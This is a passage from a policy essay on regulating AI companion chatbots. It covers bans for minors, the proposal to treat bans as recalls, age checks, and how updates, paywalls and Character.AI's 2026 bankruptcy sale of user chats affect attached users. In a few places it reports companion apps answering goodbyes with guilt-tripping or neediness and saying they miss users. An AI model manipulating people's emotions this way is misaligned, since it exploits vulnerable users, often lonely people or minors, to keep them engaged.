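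The main objection is vagueness. The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), published before the bill passed, called for testable requirements based on concrete product features. The criticism has some force, because praise and follow-up questions are part of any friendly conversation. It is much weaker against a rule on farewells, because researchers have already measured how often companion apps respond to a goodbye with guilt-tripping or neediness, and a regulator could repeat that test.

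Memory is a harder case, even though a companion can remember a user's life without claiming to need the user. The feature that comforts a lonely adult also gives a company a detailed record of a child's fears. In her Senate testimony, Megan Garcia (2025) objected to a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids."

### Bans, and the proposal to call them recalls

The strictest approach is to keep companion chatbots away from minors altogether. The federal GUARD Act, which a bipartisan group of senators introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. Michigan's proposed LEAD Act would also keep companion chatbots from minors. According to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026), New York's legislature passed S 9051 in June 2026, which bars companion chatbots for users under 18 and allows fines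 of up to $25,000 per violation.

The House passed a package of children's online safety bills on June 29, 2026, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that differences with the Senate left its future unclear. A Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own, including ones on addictive design and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* says that several senators had called the House package "toothless."

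| Approach | Example | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design duties | California's SB 243 | In force |
| Limits on manipulative features | Washington and Oregon laws | Take effect January 2027 |
| Limits on claims of sentience or emotion to children | California's Adam's Law | Takes effect July 2027 |
| State ban for minors | New York's S 9051 | Passed the legislature in June; signature unconfirmed |
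| State ban for minors | Michigan's LEAD Act | Proposed; no confirmed enactment |
| Federal ban for minors | GUARD Act | Introduced October 2025; no confirmed enactment |
| Recall and approval before sale | Bernstein's proposal | A policy proposal |

In *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, Gaia Bernstein (2026) argues that people misunderstand these bans. When a car or a drug proves unsafe, the manufacturer takes it off the market until the fault is fixed. Bernstein thinks a ban on companion chatbots for children does the same thing, and that calling it a recall rightly puts the burden on companies to prove their products are safe. In the longer run, she wants regulators to approve new companion chatbots before they go on sale.

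Part of her argument is that a company that makes its chatbot less addictive will lose users to companies that don't, which discourages any company from acting alone. A recall power would set a minimum standard for all of them. Most recalls in other industries are voluntary, and Bernstein says the power matters mainly because companies that know it exists test more carefully. Character.AI said its limits on minors were in many respects "more conservative than our peers," a position her argument predicts will be hard to keep.

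The comparison to a recall fits some bills better than others. A recall ends when the manufacturer fixes the product, so somebody has to define what counts as fixed. A bill before Wisconsin's legislature in February 2026 did this in outline. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Wisconsin Bill Would Put Guardrails On Teen Use Of Humanlike AI Chatbots* (2026), children could use humanlike chatbots that were incapable of encouraging self-harm and did not seek to displace mental health services or trusted adults. A law that bars everyone under 18, however safe the chatbot becomes, is a ban rather than a recall. Even Wisconsin's standard would be hard to meet, since no developer can prove that a language model is incapable of encouraging self-harm.

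In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) says that blanket bans and age verification repeat ineffective social media policies and could cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and parental controls. Parental controls would help families who know what their child is using. Garcia says that Sewell's parents noticed his decline, found him a therapist and confiscated his phone, and that she would have stopped him from using the app if she had known its dangers.

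Every version also has to define a companion chatbot. At the Wisconsin hearing, Kouri Marshall of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, warned that a math tutor that remembers a student's struggles and offers encouragement could fall under the bill. A narrow definition, however, can cover too little. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have been trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products. JCOTS concludes that it makes little sense to separate "AI companions" from other chatbots that people use for companionship, because the risks come from the same technology and design. On that view, a teenager barred from Character.AI could form the same attachment to ChatGPT.

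### Age checks

A rule for minors works only if the operator knows which users are minors. The operator can ask for a date of birth, but a child can enter a false one. It can also estimate age from a user's behavior or require a document such as a driver's license. SB 243's duties to minors apply only when the operator knows the user's age, which gives companies some reason not to find out. A ban with mandatory age checks removes that incentive but requires adults to prove their age too.

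If an app had a million users, 100,000 of them minors, and estimated age correctly 95% of the time for both groups, it would miss 5,000 minors and wrongly restrict 45,000 adults. About a third of the people it restricted would be adults. They could appeal by uploading identification, but the company would then hold their identity documents alongside their private conversations. Critics of the Wisconsin bill also raised this privacy risk for young people, and a coalition of technology and taxpayer groups argued that the bill could violate the First Amendment.

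Companies face the same difficulty when they act voluntarily. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported praise from child safety advocates for the company's decision, but also questions about how it would verify ages.

### What isolated teenagers might lose

Some teenagers turn to companion chatbots because they have nobody else. Bernstein cites a 2024 study of students in which 3% of participants reported that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. That figure is self-reported, and the study did not compare them with people who had talked to someone else. But if even some of them were right, a ban would take something valuable from a small number of vulnerable people.

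Defenders of companions also say that shy teenagers can practice social skills with them. Bernstein replies that young people with weak social skills are the most likely to retreat to chatbots and the least likely to seek the real encounters they need. Disagreement and embarrassment with other teenagers help them develop, and a chatbot that always reassures them removes both. Her reasoning is plausible, but for the claim about retreating she cites only a newspaper article and the American Psychological Association's advisory. JCOTS calls the scientific evidence on minors and chatbots limited. The survey of Character.AI users and the year-long study of loneliness described earlier recruited adults.

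On this evidence, rules against simulated distress and sexual content are easier to justify than a total ban, because a teenager loses little when a chatbot stops pleading with them to stay. The case for a ban depends more on how far companies can be trusted to make such rules work. JCOTS cites social media as a warning, having found that companies' voluntary commitments there were largely ineffective.

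### Laestadius on minors, and Campos-Castillo on the rest of life

Laestadius appears to have said very little in public about minors. Her Replika study had no reliable age data, and when she endorsed guardrails in the interview with Kokal, she did not mention children or age limits. UWM's note about her interview with Milwaukee station CBS 58, *Zilber College expert speaks to the benefits and dangers of AI companions*, does not mention minors either.

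In Laestadius's own state, the Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Bill 965* (2026), which concerns AI systems that simulate humanlike relationships with children, was in committee in February 2026. Wisconsin Public Radio's report on a hearing that month, which may have been on the same bill, does not mention her, and no testimony by her on Wisconsin's chatbot bills has been found. She supports guardrails in general, but that does not show whether she would support a ban.

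Campos-Castillo says that the risk extends throughout life, including the transitions into adulthood and retirement. This may be partly because both transitions can separate people from friends or colleagues they used to see every day. JCOTS also found documented emotional harms among both adults and minors, and its first recommendation is to reduce extreme harms for all users.

A White House executive order discouraged states from passing onerous AI laws but exempted child safety protections, which JCOTS says is why several states focused on minors. Under a ban like New York's, a student who turned 18 and left home for college would lose the ban's protection during one of the transitions that Campos-Castillo considers risky.

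## When a company changes or shuts down a companion

A ban on companion chatbots also takes companions away from people who are already attached to them. An update, a paywall or a shutdown can do the same. In Laestadius's Replika study, users described harm from losing the chatbot as well as from using it.

### Updates and the 2020 paywall

Laestadius and colleagues found that distraught posts increased on the Replika users' forum whenever the app had a significant software update. Users depended on a particular character they had developed with the app, and were upset when the character stopped behaving like itself. One lonely user felt they had lost a "friend" because of a move toward scripted therapy exercises. Another, who didn't know about an update, assumed that "even their Replika" hated them until they read other people's posts about the update.

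The greatest disruption came in late 2020, when users reported that Luka had moved many free features into its paid subscription. Some defended the company, accepting that it needed revenue, but more described serious harm to their mental health. Several struggled because they couldn't afford to pay, and some of these users mentioned self-harm or suicidal thoughts. One user cried themselves to sleep after losing the only friend who would not leave them. Another accused the developers of killing and "lobotomizing" the friends of lonely and depressed people. Users knew that Luka controlled the app, but they saw their Replika as a separate individual that the company could also hurt.

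Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues found the same kind of reaction in *I tell him everything that I do*, an analysis of 111 Replika posts and 4,401 comments collected in May 2024. When new restrictions or bugs changed the chatbot, users described something like betrayal or abandonment by a real companion. About half the posts in the pool they sampled from were the most popular of 2023, which probably favors dramatic events. Like the 2022 study, this one therefore can't show how common the reaction is.

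### Whether companies owe users continued access

Laestadius and her coauthors write that companions "exist at the discretion of third parties." They ask what ethical obligation, "if any," developers have to preserve access to chatbots that users have formed relationships with, and leave the answer to future research.

The argument for a duty is that companies invite the attachment and profit from it. Luka advertised Replika as a companion that cares, which makes it harder for the company to treat a paywall as an ordinary pricing decision. The argument against is that a strict duty would force companies to run a product forever, even at a loss. Character.AI was losing $8–9 million a month with about 12 million monthly users, according to a Reuters report cited in 爱范儿's Chinese article *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* ("When an AI companion company dies," 2026). A company in that position can't promise permanent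 access, but it could accept the more modest duty of withdrawing companions carefully.

### Replika in 2023 and the end of Soulmate

On February 2, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. It cited the app's lack of age checks and the risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. Within days, users in other countries also found that their Replikas would no longer engage in erotic roleplay.

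Luka removed erotic roleplay around the time of the Italian order, but the order concerned personal data and did not require Luka to remove the feature for adults worldwide. In earlier research summarized by Henriksen and colleagues, some users linked the removal to legal and cultural opposition to adult content, and others suspected Luka of manipulating them.

In late March 2023, Luka let people who had joined before February 1 return to the earlier version. In 2025, the Italian authority fined the company €5 million for breaking data protection law, including through inadequate age checks. The fine did not concern the distress that followed the removal.

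Soulmate closed entirely in September 2023, so its users had no earlier version to return to. Jaime Banks published a study of their grief in 2024, titled *Deletion, departure, death*. The title reflects how differently they understood the closure, from the end of a piece of software to a bereavement. Some users tried to recreate their companions on other apps.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a US company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganizes or sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users it hoped to find a buyer who would keep the platform running, and would otherwise wind it down. The post linked to support resources but did not mention grief or the loss of a character. The company also reminded users that they could export their data or delete their accounts,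 and said it intended to warn subscribers before any change to paid features.

The dispute that followed was mostly about the users' chats. Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia soon set nine conditions for any buyer, including honoring users' existing opt-outs, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*. On November 5 the company filed a draft contract for buyers that contained none of the nine conditions, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

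On November 14, Character.AI chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been incorporated in Delaware the day before. The bidder offered to pay $10 million in cash and take on some liabilities, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's backer confidential. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, the judge instead made disclosure a condition of approving the opening bid, and the company named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

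The sale covered the chats of more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors. People had told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The records also link each chat to the user's IP address and, for users Character.AI had flagged, to any risk score it gave them. Efforts to detect users in danger can therefore create another sensitive record that a company might later sell.

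By late November the coalition had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the proposed terms meant the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data, and could resell the chats. The attorneys general asked the court to reject those terms, exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale, and add conditions to protect users.

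They also wanted to exclude AI models trained on the sensitive data. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) explains that deleting the chats might not be enough, because a model can retain personal information from its training and people can sometimes extract it. He points to a 2022 case in which WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy data collected from children under 13 and any models built with it. Jones wanted the court to pause the sale of Character.AI's data and models until it could establish how the company had built them.

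On December 2, Character.ai named Smirks and Pangs the winning bidder for its platform, with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Disney won a separate, non-exclusive license to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. If the platform sale falls through, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, can buy the platform.

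Character.AI denies that this is "a sale of user data to a data buyer." It says the chats will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and histories. The buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or the associated data, so the attorneys general seem to have won much of what they asked for about children's chats.

In their filing, as quoted by Hong, the attorneys general objected to the sale of chats that users wrote when they were minors. The sale may still include some of these chats, because the company's announcement excludes only users who are under 18. Someone who confided in a character at 16 may have since turned 18, and a child who registered with a false date of birth could count as an adult unless the company's age-estimation system has identified them. In the announcement, the company does not address either group or mention any limit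 on how the buyer may use or resell adults' chats. It says only that the buyer is "committed to" high safety and privacy standards.

The court still has to approve both deals. It has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, 2026, and the company expects to complete the sales around December 31.

### When protecting users means taking the companion away

In the sale, protecting users' privacy conflicts with preserving their companions. A companion can refer back to what a user said because the company has kept it. A court order to delete every intimate chat before the sale would keep those chats from the buyer, but it would also erase much of what made each character familiar to users. If all the chats transfer, adults keep their companions, but a company they never chose gets their intimate chats. Excluding minors' accounts protects teenagers' privacy, but teenagers, who have already lost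 open-ended chat with the characters, may also lose old conversations they still valued.

Safety rules create a similar conflict. Suppose a regulator required Replika to stop saying that it misses its users, a change that follows from Laestadius's findings. New users would not notice the change, but someone who had exchanged affectionate messages with the same character for three years might find that it had suddenly turned cold and conclude, like the user who missed the news of an update, that it now hated them.

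Bernstein's comparison of bans to product recalls has a weakness here, because a companion's personality is part of what its user is attached to. Drivers don't mind getting a recalled car back with new brakes, but a repaired companion may not feel like the same one to its user.

Regulators could exempt existing users, much as Luka did in March 2023. That would spare them the loss but leave the people most likely to be dependent with the version the regulator considers harmful. An exemption would be indefensible for dangerous faults, such as replies that encourage suicide, but easier to defend for a change of tone, at least for a few months. No study described here compares the distress of withdrawal with the harm of continued use, so we can't tell from the evidence how long an exemption should last. Possible distress is a reason to plan a withdrawal carefully, but it doesn't justify keeping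 an unsafe product on the market.

### Ways to soften a withdrawal

Most of the remedies below come from what companies have done, and the limits on selling data come from the attorneys general. None of them come from Laestadius's 2022 paper.

| Remedy | Who proposes or uses it | Does a law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Character.AI, for changes to paid features | EU consumer law does for many harmful changes to digital services; New York's companion law and SB 243 do not |
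| Gradual withdrawal | Character.AI, for teenagers in 2025 | Not under New York's companion law or SB 243 |
| Export of chats | Character.AI | EU and California privacy laws give people a right to copies of their personal data |
| Links to human support | Character.AI | New York and California require crisis referrals, but not because a service is closing |
| Limits on selling intimate data | The attorneys general | Partly, under bankruptcy, privacy and consumer protection laws |

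Companies can easily give advance notice, and the Replika posts provide some support for doing so. A warning that the character will behave differently after an update could stop users from blaming themselves for the change. Notice would also give people time to say goodbye and arrange other support, though it would not prevent grief and, in a shutdown, might start it earlier.

A gradual withdrawal, such as Character.AI's temporary two-hour limit for teenagers, gives users more time. A company can only do this while it can still pay to run the service, so a law would have to require companies to set money aside or plan for closure in advance. Not every transition period is a gradual withdrawal. When the Chinese chatbot Doubao removed its user-created characters in July 2026, it kept the data until October 15, but users could no longer talk to the characters, 爱范儿 reported.

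An exported chat history preserves a record of the relationship, but it isn't enough to reproduce how the companion would respond to new messages. According to the same article, a character's personality comes from its written description, the underlying language model, the memory system and the safety rules working together. Users could give the transcript to another app and get a rough imitation, which some might find comforting and others upsetting. Character.AI has not promised that its characters could move to another company if the platform closed.

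Links to human support would help most if that support dealt with the loss itself. A general list of crisis lines is useful to someone who is suicidal, but a person grieving for a chatbot may expect a stranger on the phone to find the grief ridiculous. Companies could tell crisis services about a planned shutdown so that crisis staff know what callers are talking about.

Existing law is strongest on the sale of intimate data. Federal law bars companies from sharing the personal information of children under 13 without a parent's verified permission. Character.AI told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." When a bankrupt company wants to sell personal data despite such a promise, the US Bankruptcy Code requires an independent privacy ombudsman to be involved before the court can approve the sale. According to the list of filings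 published by Jones, Lucy Thomson was appointed ombudsman in this case on November 18, which left 13 days before the auction.

The court could ease the conflict between privacy and continuity by attaching conditions to the sale. It could let the buyer use adults' old chats to keep their characters running, but forbid the buyer to resell the chats, use them for advertising or train new models on them without each user's consent. Users who did not want the new owner to have their chats could delete them before the transfer, if the company gave them clear notice and enough time.
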